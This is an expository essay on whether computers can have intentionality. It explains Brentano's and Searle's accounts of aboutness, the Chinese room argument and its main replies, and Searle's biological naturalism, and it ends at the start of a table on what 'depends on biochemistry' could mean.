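# Can computers have intentionality, and does mental content depend on the chemistry of the brain?

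## What intentionality is, and the three questions in dispute

A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. People have long disputed whether a computer could have intentionality, and the best-known denial is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In it, Searle wrote that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins" as lactation or photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and Searle saw no better reason to expect a simulation of thinking to produce thought. Many of his opponents hold that thinking is more like doing a sum, where the right operations give the right result in any material.

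The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a mind aimed at its object as an archer aims at a target. Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", so that whoever loves must love something, and whoever judges must affirm or deny something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reads the passage as making three claims: that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, that their objects have a peculiar status, which Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states, and nothing else, have intentionality. Scholars still argue about what the second claim means, but Brentano later clarified one part of it, stating that a thinker must exist but the thing thought of need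 not. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one, an example from the American philosophers Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987).

In a note to his 1980 paper, Searle defines intentionality more narrowly than Brentano, as a feature of *certain* mental states, those directed at or about objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs, desires and intentions qualify, but undirected anxiety and depression do not. Someone can be anxious about an exam, for example, while someone who simply woke up anxious may not be anxious about anything. Pain is less clear, because people feel pains as located, as Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality*, so a pain might well be about the part of the body that hurts. These borderline cases matter little to the dispute over computers, since both sides agree that beliefs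 have intentionality if anything does.

### A belief and an intention about the same rain

Suppose a woman sees drops running down her window and comes to believe that it is raining. She has washing on the line, so she also intends to bring it in.

The *content* of an intentional state is what the state represents. Her belief has the content that it is raining, and her intention has the content that she brings the washing in. Content differs from the object that a state is about. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but as Dennett and Haugeland note, Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. The two beliefs would have different contents, though they are about the same man. Content also differs from attitude. The woman could hope or fear that it is raining, and the content would stay the same. Searle writes this structure as S(p), where S is the type of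 state and p is the content, so Believes(it is raining) and Fears(it is raining) have the same p.

The *conditions of satisfaction* of a state are what has to be the case for it to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if it is carried out. Beliefs and intentions also differ in which side has to change when mind and world disagree, which Searle calls *direction of fit*. A belief has to match the world (mind-to-world fit), so if the drops on the glass came from a neighbour's sprinkler, the woman's belief is false and she ought to give it up. An intention requires the world to come to match it (world-to-mind fit). If the washing is still on the line an hour later, her intention has failed, but the fault lies in what she did or did not do, and the intention was not false. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made the point in 1957 with a shopping list.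 If a shopper's basket does not match his list, he has made a mistake in shopping. If a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, and the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective should correct the list.

The sprinkler is also a case of *misrepresentation*, in which a state's content is false of what caused the state. Any theory of content has to allow for such cases, which is hard to do.

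Searle gives intentions one further condition. An intention succeeds only if that very intention causes the action, according to *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on his theory. Suppose the woman's husband fetches the washing before she has left her chair. Her desire for dry washing is fulfilled, but she has not carried out her intention, because it did not cause anything. So on this account, intention is compatible with causation and cannot succeed without it.

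### Being about something, being conscious, and intending to act

In English, intentionality is easily confused with having intentions, and discussions of machine minds often mix both with consciousness. Ordinary cases can involve one without the others.

An intention to do something is one kind of intentional state, alongside belief, hope, regret and many others. As Speaks puts it, intentions are no more essential to intentionality than beliefs are. A person can believe that it rained yesterday, and so have a state that is about something, without intending anything. So a machine could in principle have content without having plans or purposes.

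A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to smell coffee. On Searle's view, undirected anxiety is phenomenally conscious without being about anything. Conversely, a state may be about something without being phenomenally conscious. Most people would say that the woman at the window believes that 5 is a prime number even while she is thinking only about her washing, and some philosophers doubt that there is ever anything it is like to believe that. Searle himself came to hold that a state must be at least available to consciousness to count as mental, but this is a substantive thesis and not part of the definition of intentionality. Showing that computers have no experiences would therefore not be enough to show that their states have no content.

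### Original and derived intentionality

A map seems to be a counterexample to Brentano's claim that only mental states have intentionality. In Speaks's example, a curving blue stripe on a map of South Bend, Indiana, is about the St. Joseph River, but the stripe is not a mental state. The usual answer is that the stripe is about the river only because people drew it and read it that way, so its aboutness comes from their minds. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality* (Searle says "intrinsic") is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The woman's belief that it is raining seems to have this kind, since nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about the rain.

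A thermometer is harder to classify because its column rises with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking. It may therefore seem to indicate the temperature by itself, much as smoke indicates fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that causal theories of content take this natural kind of meaning as their model, and that they have had great trouble with misrepresentation. For example, a thermometer hung in direct sun may read 35 degrees when the air is at 25. The height of the liquid still matches the temperature of the bulb, and the reading is an error only because somebody hung the thermometer there to measure the *air*. So the content that can be false, "the air is at 35 degrees", is derived from the user's purpose, even though the link between heat and height is not.

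Searle applies the distinction to computers. He says that any intentionality they appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the same idea with a chess computer. Some of its internal states represent the current position on the board, but because the machine is a tool, it is natural to say that those states are about the board only through us. Dennett and Haugeland find this idea persuasive but add that it "is not really an argument". The approach they favour denies that human mental states have any deeper, unborrowed aboutness either.

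A state's intentionality is original if it is not explained by some other intentional state, though it may still be explained in another way. Speaks reports that most recent theorists expect to explain original intentionality in terms of something that is not itself intentional, such as causal links or biological functions.

### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a set of rules for handling symbols that identify each symbol by its shape alone. Searle says this is all "formal" means in his argument. "Shape" covers any physical difference the rules can use to distinguish symbols, so it includes a pattern of voltages in a chip as well as a mark on paper.

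Take a pocket calculator adding 2 and 2. It stores each 2 as the string 0010. To add two strings, the rules work column by column from the right:

- A column with no 1s gives 0.
- A column with one 1 gives 1.
- A column with two 1s gives 0 and passes a 1 to the next column on the left.
- A column with three 1s gives 1 and also passes a 1 to the left.

For 0010 + 0010, the rightmost column gives 0. The next column has two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries a 1 to the third column. The third column then has a single 1 and gives 1, and the last gives 0. The result is 0100, and a further rule lights up the display segments that form a "4". None of the rules refers to the number two or any other number. Anyone able to tell a 1 from a 0 could follow them without knowing that they had to do with arithmetic.

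*Implementation* is the relation between an abstract program like this one and a physical system that runs it. In the calculator, a higher voltage on a wire might stand for 1 and a lower one for 0. The calculator implements the program if its circuits cause the voltages to change in step with the rules, so that whenever the rules call for a 1, the wire in question goes to the higher voltage. Many other things could implement the same program. Searle mentions water pipes, and also a design by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum for a computer that consists of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. (Philosophers disagree about whether implementation is a plain physical fact or depends on how somebody chooses to describe the system.)

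*Syntax* is the shapes of the symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. Searle says that a computer that answers "2 plus 2 equals?" with "4" has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. He argued for this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for handling symbols to answer questions in a language he does not understand.

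### Functionalism and computational functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, the belief that it is raining is roughly the state that seeing rain tends to produce and that makes a person who wants dry washing bring it in. The definition doesn't specify what physically plays this role. Neurons play it in people, but something quite different might play it in an octopus or a Martian. Functionalism therefore makes it easy to accept *multiple realisability*, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems.

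Computational functionalism adds that the relevant role is computational, so running the right program is enough for a mind. Searle calls this "strong AI" and summarizes it as the claim that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. Other functionalists need not accept this analogy, though Searle treats them as committed to it. They can hold that the role of a belief about rain includes being caused by rain, or that the role of fear includes a racing heart, and a program alone guarantees neither. They would then reject the analogy but still think that the material doesn't matter as long as something plays the whole role.

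### The three questions

The last of the questions turns on two more terms. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. *Compatibilism* is the view that determinism nevertheless leaves room for free or intentional action. The dispute as a whole divides into three questions:

1. **Sufficiency:** is running a program ever sufficient for content?
2. **Chemistry:** does content need the brain's chemistry?
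3. **Determinism:** can a determined system have intentions?

Computational functionalists hold that the right computation is sufficient for intentionality and that mental content does not depend on the brain's chemistry. They have no particular reason to worry about determinism. Searle denies that computation is sufficient. He thinks intentionality probably does depend on chemistry, though some chemistry other than ours might also produce it. He is at least uneasy about determinism. Metapsychology's *Rationality in Action*, a review of one of his later books, reports that he denies that rational actions have sufficient causes and finds a gap between a person's beliefs and desires and what the person goes on to do. This denial falls short of saying that a determined system could have no intentions.

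One can reject the computational view without accepting Searle's biochemical view, as a theory from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan shows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her account, a thing can represent only if it can also misrepresent, and it can misrepresent only if it has a function that it can fail to fulfil. A thing's function is what it was selected to do, as hearts were selected to pump blood. Having a function is necessary for content but not sufficient, since hearts have a function but are not about anything.

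Someone who thinks mental content depends on functions that come from a history of selection should say that running the right program is not sufficient for it. A machine that came together by accident could run the same program as a thinking creature, but with no history of selection, its states would have no functions and so no content. Someone with this view should also say that content doesn't depend on the brain's chemistry, because if creatures with silicon brains had evolved by natural selection, their states could have functions just as ours do. And they can accept that creatures in a deterministic world could have intentionality, because those creatures would still vary and some would still leave more offspring than others. These three answers are consistent, and they differ from both Searle's and the computationalist's.

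The three questions are not completely independent. If running a program is sufficient for mental content, and programs can run on silicon, then content does not need the brain's chemistry. If running a program is not sufficient, it remains open whether content depends on that chemistry and what a thinking thing would need besides a program.

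## The Chinese room argument and the replies to it

Searle's case against sufficiency began with programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale built in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he didn't, although that isn't in the story. It infers this from a *script*, a stored outline of what people normally do in restaurants.

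Searle says that supporters of strong AI claim that a machine running such a program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He adds in a note that Schank himself need not hold either claim. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Schank writing in 1978 that his program "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". By 2015 he was denying that any computer understands what people tell it.

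### The man in the room

To test the first claim, Searle imagines running the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing:

1. The first batch is a large pile of text, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules identify every symbol by its shape.
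3. The third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he has just received.

The people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. He doesn't know that they use these names. After enough practice, his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to a reader outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good.

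Searle knows what the English stories are about but understands nothing of the Chinese ones. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (his German is worse than his French), but says that in this case he has none. Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. He is more cautious about whether symbol manipulation plays a part in human understanding. He admits he hasn't shown that it plays none, only that nobody has given a reason to think it does.

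Alan Turing described a person executing a program in 1948, decades before Searle. His "paper machine" for chess was a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. Searle added the question of what the person understood. He also stipulated that the answers would be perfect, which some critics long considered a weakness. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument partly because he thought such a fluent program was so far off as to be science fiction, an objection that the fluency of later programs has weakened.

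### The argument in axioms

Searle later restated the argument without the room. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gives three axioms and a conclusion:

- **Axiom 1.** A computer program is purely formal, or syntactic.
- **Axiom 2.** People's minds have contents, or semantics.
- **Axiom 3.** Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- **Conclusion.** A program alone neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

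Few of Searle's opponents dispute the first two axioms, at least as descriptions of programs on paper and of people. Churchland and Churchland argue in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which appeared alongside Searle's article, that axiom 3 is "already carrying 90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it. They think it begs the question, since classical AI was a bet that the right syntactic processes, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the mental states that people have.

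Searle gives inconsistent reasons for accepting axiom 3. He says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, but also that it is at one level true by definition, and later that it is a logical truth. If it is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and the axiom means only that the *concept* of a symbol's shape doesn't include its meaning. Someone who believes in strong AI can accept that and still hold that a system with the right syntactic organisation will in fact have states with meaning. To rule this out, axiom 3 has to be a substantive claim, and the thought experiment has to support it.

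There is also a gap between axiom 1 and the conclusion. Axiom 1 is about programs, but a program does nothing until it runs, and strong AI attributes a mind to a program *running* on a physical machine. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrates the gap with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody fails because following a recipe is a physical process. Searle has a partial defence, since recipes specify ingredients such as flour and butter while programs specify none. Still, the parody shows that "syntax is not enough" doesn't by itself imply "running the program is not enough".

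### Could something other than the man understand?

Searle presented the argument to several AI researchers before he published it, and he answers six of their replies. The *systems reply* has caused him the most trouble. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

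Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the stories were about. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is only a part of the man and he doesn't understand Chinese.

This answer reverses the direction of the inference. Searle originally argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, doesn't. Arguing from part to whole is invalid in general, since a cashier may own no lorries while the firm she works for owns fifty. Once the man has memorised the rules, Searle is arguing from a whole to one of its parts, which is also invalid in general. Jack Copeland compares the case to catching a cricket ball. Modules in a fielder's brain solve tensor equations to get his hand to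 the ball, though the fielder may have no idea how to solve one. In the same way, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Copeland's objection is only that Searle's premise doesn't entail that nothing in the room understands Chinese, so he doesn't have to show that something does.

Searle compares the two supposed subsystems in the man's head. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, which nobody was disputing. His stronger objection is that we have no reason to believe in a second subsystem that understands. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between is reason enough, he says, then his stomach understands things too, because one can describe it as processing information.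 A supporter of strong AI would presumably reply that only some programs produce understanding and the stomach isn't running one of them. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think that the room is running one.

*A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer 2009) argues that even if the story establishes that the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker, Searle needs a further premise to reach axiom 3. Shaffer calls this premise SM: if the man lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer thinks the usual systems replies beg the question as badly as Searle does, since they simply assert that the man or the room understands. He instead describes a possible world like ours in which, by a law of nature, semantic properties emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. A man in that world could follow rules that are not rich enough and understand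 no Chinese, though richer rules would have given him understanding. His failure would not be evidence that syntax is insufficient, so SM is false in that world. Shaffer adds that this world may be the actual one.

Searle can reply in two ways. Because he allowed his man "any formal program you like", he can insist that the man runs the rich program and ask again whether the man understands. He can also point out that in Shaffer's world the syntax produces meaning only with the help of a special law. Searle defines strong AI as the claim that thinking is nothing more than running the program, and a world where thinking requires an extra law does little to support that claim. But Shaffer's example does weaken a broader use of the Chinese room, because nothing in Searle's story rules out a natural law in our world by which running certain programs always gives rise to understanding. If there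 were such a law, computers that ran those programs would understand.

### The virtual mind

The *virtual mind reply* holds that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a person distinct from both the man in the room and the computer. David Cole argued for this in 1991 using questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If people outside asked the room these questions in Chinese, the answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. A video game is a rough analogy, since one console can run a clever character and a stupid one at once, and neither character is the console.

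Cole supports this with a room that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions and the Korean answers another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind the answers, there are two of them, and they can't both be the one man turning the pages. So Searle's report that he understands no Chinese doesn't show that nobody in the room does. Cole agrees with Searle that no digital machine could understand a language, but he denies that the machine is what would do the understanding.

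William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, accepts part of this in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*. He thinks the understanding belongs to a process, in the computer scientist's sense of a program being executed, and that in a sense even the man understands Chinese, despite his denials. The physicist Roger Penrose finds the whole idea implausible. He imagines the population of India carrying out the program, and he can't believe that their work would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting anyone's consciousness.

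Cole's argument shows that if there are minds behind the Chinese and Korean answers, there are two, but it doesn't show that there are any. A novelist can give two characters incompatible memories and answer letters on behalf of both, though only one mind is writing. But the mere possibility of minds behind the answers is enough to block Searle's inference, because his argument was meant to prove that running the program produces no understanding.

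Searle could close the gap by adding the premise that the man must be able to become aware of any understanding his work produces. Searle's later view that mental states must be at least available to consciousness doesn't quite supply this premise, because a virtual person might have a consciousness of its own that the man couldn't access. Searle finds this absurd, and many readers agree, but the story of the room contains no separate argument against it.

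### Adding a body or a brain

Three of the remaining replies change the machine. In the *robot reply*, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle observes that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols are still meaningless to him.

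Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that instantiating the brain's program is not sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. A little man in the head may be the wrong sort of causal link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right link was, a problem now known as symbol grounding. If the robot destroyed Tokyo while Searle sat inside consulting his rule book, nobody would convict Searle, since he wouldn't know what the robot was doing. His ignorance is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot understands.

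In the *brain simulator reply*, the program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is understanding a story. Searle calls this an odd reply for a supporter of strong AI, because the theory was meant to explain minds without studying brains. He then imagines the man in the room operating a huge set of water pipes instead of handling symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse. The man's rules tell him which taps to turn, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He says that the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce intentional states.

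As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the evidence has changed at this point. In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. With the pipes he is only a man turning taps, and the verdict depends on a feeling that waterworks can't understand. Leibniz had appealed to a similar feeling three centuries ago when he imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. The trouble is that a brain of that size would look no better. A visitor would see squirts of neurotransmitter and nothing that looked like understanding Chinese. Searle can say that we know brains think, and so we do, but we don't know it from how their parts look. So the look of the pipes shouldn't count for much either. (A harder version of the case, in which chips gradually replace a living person's neurons, raises problems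 of its own.)

The *combination reply* draws on the earlier replies and imagines a robot with a simulated human brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle concedes that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to this robot if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would withdraw the attribution and regard the robot as an ingenious dummy once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He contrasts the robot with dogs and apes. Their behaviour also makes no sense to us without intentional states, but we can see that their eyes and skin are made of stuff like ours.

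It is less clear whether we should withdraw the attribution of intentionality. Learning how something works doesn't usually show that it lacks a mind, and a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that she lacks one. Searle must treat the discovery of a program differently, and his reason is that programs don't suffice for understanding. But that is the conclusion he is defending, so his answer to the combination reply can be only as strong as his answers to the earlier replies.

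### Other minds and many mansions

Searle answers two other replies briefly. According to one, the *other minds reply*, we know that other people understand things only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we must credit it with understanding too. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that what we attribute can't just be computation and its output, since those can occur without the mental state.

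The distinction is a good one, but it assumes the Chinese room argument has already established that the two can occur separately. Searle also needs to explain why behaviour would be weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in other unfamiliar beings. If fluent visitors with an unfamiliar chemistry arrived from another planet, we would probably credit them with understanding well before we had examined their insides. His partial answer is that behaviour is good evidence of a mind until we know how to explain it without supposing one, and he thinks we already know how to do this for a computer.

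The *many mansions reply* is that digital computers are merely today's technology, and that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires. Searle objects only that this redefines AI as whatever artificially produces cognition, and so drops the precise thesis he set out to refute. He's right about that, but the Churchlands show that the looser project has some content. They describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea that Carver Mead's group at Caltech built from analogue chips. These respond in real time to real light and sound, and their circuits follow the anatomy of the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea, but they contain no neurochemicals. The Churchlands don't claim that the retina sees anything. They argue that which features of the brain matter is an empirical question, and that engineers can investigate it by building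 things.

### Boden's English reply

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that the room contains more understanding than Searle suggests, because the man must understand English to follow his rules. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04* quotes her conclusion that running a program, on a person or on a machine, "does involve understanding-at least of the rule-book." Boden also denies that a program is pure syntax, because it makes things happen in a machine. She thinks these built-in effects give it a "toehold in semantics", with semantics understood causally. *Weak Strong AI* builds on her reply to defend the modest thesis that a computer can in some cases achieve understanding solely by running a program.

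One problem with Boden's reply is that a computer doesn't read its instructions as the man does. Voltages make its transistors change state, and no part of it has to know English or any other language. The man may need English only because Searle chose a person to play the processor. If so, his English is no evidence that processors understand anything, though it does make him a less faithful stand-in for a computer than Searle assumes. And even if a processor "understands" an instruction to copy a string to another place, it would not thereby understand what the Chinese means, including anything about hamburgers, and that is the understanding in dispute.

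### The luminous room

The Churchlands' main objection is a parody set shortly after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic might have argued that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. The sceptic would conclude that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support the third premise, the sceptic imagines a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

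The sceptic would be wrong, because the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, and the waves he makes are far too long and weak for human eyes to detect. The Churchlands conclude that what people can imagine about a dark room is a poor guide to the nature of light, and that Searle's "semantically dark" room is no better a guide to meaning. They agree with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they dispute his claim to *know* axiom 3. They also expect classical AI to fail, but because it performs poorly on tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

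Searle replies that the two cases aren't analogous. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which further research could connect with light. Formal symbols have no physical powers at all, beyond causing the next step of the program when the machine is running, and there is nothing more to discover about 0s and 1s. He adds an argument from reinterpretation. Suppose that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone watching through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The symbols fit all three readings, so Searle concludes that they have no meaning of their own. (He went on to argue that even syntax exists only relative to an observer.)

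Searle then presents the Churchlands with a dilemma. If they mean syntax in the abstract, it has no causal powers, and the analogy with light fails. If they mean the physics of the hardware, the analogy works but doesn't support strong AI, according to which the hardware is irrelevant.

Searle's dilemma leaves out the option his opponents mostly have in mind. When a machine runs a program, its physical states come to depend on one another in a particular pattern, so that one voltage would have been different if another had been. This pattern has real effects, though many different materials could have it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, thinks that reorganising these dependencies "is precisely what could give something a mind". This third option may be false, but Searle can't dismiss it by pointing out that numerals on a page are inert. His chess example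 is a stronger objection. If all that matters is the pattern of symbols inside the room, it is hard to see what makes them about hamburgers and not about chess bishops. To answer that, a critic will probably need to appeal to something outside the room, which leads back to the robot reply.

Searle also thought his argument applied to the Churchlands' favoured alternative, networks of simple units working in parallel. He imagines a gym full of English speakers who play the parts of nodes and synapses, and says that nobody there understands Chinese and the system has no way to learn. Anatoly Mickevich published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium act as a computer for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence of Portuguese. The Churchlands reply that no neuron in a person's brain understands English either. They add that a faithful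 model of a brain would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the populations of over 10,000 Earths, so a gym is too small to test anyone's intuitions.

Searle counters that a serial machine can carry out any computation that a parallel one can. If the man in the original room is computationally equivalent to the gym and understands nothing by doing the computations, the gym understands nothing either. This argument works against anyone who thinks that only computation matters and that the room understands only if the man does. It works less well against the Churchlands, who care about how a system gets its answers as well as which answers it gets.

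### If nothing in the room understands

If Searle is right that there is no understanding in the man, the system, or any virtual person, then strong AI is false. Strong AI, as he puts it in 1990, is the thesis that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, because running the right program is all there is to thinking. The room would be a counterexample, and understanding would have to depend on something that two machines running the same program need not share.

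The Chinese room argument, even if sound, would not show that computers can't think. Searle says that he hasn't tried to prove this, and that for all we know someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Every real computer has physical properties as well as a program. Searle's own machines give off heat and hum, and he sees no logically compelling reason why they couldn't give off consciousness too. He regards the idea as scientifically out of the question, but says that the argument was never supposed to refute it.

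A machine might understand Chinese because of its chemistry, because its symbols have the right causal connections with the things they stand for, such as actual hamburgers, or because of how it came to have those symbols. Searle favours the first kind of answer, but the Chinese room doesn't settle which is right, since it shows only that following the rule book isn't enough for understanding.

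## Searle's biological naturalism

Searle's account of what thinking requires besides a program starts with the brain. He holds that brain processes cause mental states, and that these states are themselves features of the brain. When a woman sees drops on her window and believes that it is raining, the firing of her neurons produces the belief. The belief is a feature of many neurons in her brain working together, though no single neuron has it.

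Searle usually compares consciousness to the liquidity of water. *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* quotes him calling consciousness a higher-level property of the brain in the same "utterly harmless" sense that liquidity is a higher-level property of H<sub>2</sub>O molecules. No single molecule is liquid. Water is liquid because its molecules slide past one another, and it becomes solid when they settle into a lattice.

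Searle named this view *biological naturalism*. According to Closer to Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism*, he concluded in 2007 that conscious states exist in the brain as features of the whole system and have real effects. He thinks the same of intentions. If the woman intends to bring in her washing, her intention is a state of her brain, and it helps cause her to get out of her chair.

### Dualism, materialism and who is guilty of what

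Searle rejects both dualism and materialism. Dualists hold that minds, or at least mental properties, are something over and above the physical world. Searle thinks that mental states belong to our biological history as much as digestion does, which no traditional dualist would accept. Materialists often try to show that a mental state is nothing but something else, such as a pattern of neuron firings or a disposition to behave in certain ways. Searle thinks that mental states are real in their own right and that no description in other terms can replace them. According to Closer to Truth, he was pleased that his account mentions none of the traditional theories, and he thought that anyone who took science seriously and forgot the history of philosophy would come up with it.

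Some critics think he is a dualist anyway. Prata (2012), in *É o naturalismo biológico uma concepção fisicalista?*, argues that Searle accepts the dualists' basic argument that mental properties are irreducible, and can't show that this is compatible with physicalism. Prata concludes that biological naturalism is a variety of property dualism, the view that there is only one kind of stuff but some of it has irreducibly mental properties. The comparison with water doesn't help Searle, because liquidity is reducible. The way the molecules move and attract one another fully explains why water is liquid. If beliefs could be explained in the same way, Searle's view would be ordinary materialism.

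*John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid* objects that Searle's explanation of how consciousness can have effects confuses causing something with constituting it. The distinction also matters for his comparisons of the mind to both liquidity and milk. Water's liquidity just is its molecules sliding past one another, whereas milk is a separate substance that a mammary gland produces. A belief can't be related to neurons in both ways.

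Searle also accuses his opponents of dualism. He argues that a program is independent of whatever runs it, so the same program could in principle run on an electronic machine, an immaterial soul or Hegel's world spirit. If having a mind is just running a program, what is mental about the mind has no intrinsic connection with the brain. He grants that this isn't Descartes's dualism of two substances, but he thinks it still separates the mind from the brain's actual properties, as Descartes did. He also thinks AI researchers don't notice this because they spend so much time denouncing dualism.

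Searle's charge that functionalism is a form of dualism seems only partly fair. People have made clocks out of brass, quartz and sand, so being a clock has no intrinsic connection with brass, yet nobody is a dualist about clocks. A functionalist can likewise say that every actual mind consists of some physical thing doing the right job. Searle is right that functionalism doesn't rule out minds made of soul-stuff, but functionalists don't have to believe that any exist. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) makes a similar accusation against Searle. He thinks that the power Searle attributes to biochemistry is the one Descartes attributed to immaterial souls, and that calling it biochemical makes it no less mysterious.

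### The derivation of 1980

Searle presents his paper as an exploration of two propositions and what follows from them:

1. Certain processes in the brain are sufficient for intentionality. (He takes this to be an empirical fact.)
2. Running a program is never sufficient by itself for intentionality. (The Chinese room is his argument for this.)
3. So the brain doesn't produce intentionality just by running a program. (From 1 and 2.)
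4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. (From 1.)
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers. (From 2 and 4.)

Step 3 follows if it means that a program can't be the whole explanation of how the brain produces intentionality. A program could still be part of the explanation, as Searle admits.

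Step 4 is harder to interpret. Searle calls it a trivial consequence of step 1, but two things can each be sufficient for an effect without otherwise being alike. Lightning and a dropped match are each sufficient to start a forest fire, though the match has few of lightning's other powers. So step 1 doesn't imply that a thinking machine must work the way a brain does. Step 4 is safe if it means only that a thinking machine must have at least the power to produce intentionality. Searle made it clear in his 1990 article that he meant something this weak. He compared the claim to saying that an electric engine must have at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, which leaves open how either engine works.

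On this weak reading, step 4 is true but gives no reason to reject strong AI. If running the right program did produce intentionality, a computer running it would have the required power. Everything in step 5 that a supporter of strong AI would dispute comes from step 2. Searle seems to have agreed, since he told his commentators that the brain's causal powers are not by themselves an argument against strong AI. The derivation therefore offers no separate argument against strong AI to anyone who thinks the Chinese room fails.

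The weak reading explains why Searle allows that some machines, and perhaps beings with a different chemistry, could think. He says that a machine obviously could think, because we are such machines. He thinks that an artificial machine could too if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, since duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. He also allows that intentionality might arise from different chemical principles. Perhaps Martians have it, he says, though their brains are made of different stuff. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise.

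### Four meanings of "depends on biochemistry"

Searle's sentence comparing intentionality with lactation could mean at least four things, and he doesn't hold all of them.

| What the claim could mean | Searle's position |
|---|---|
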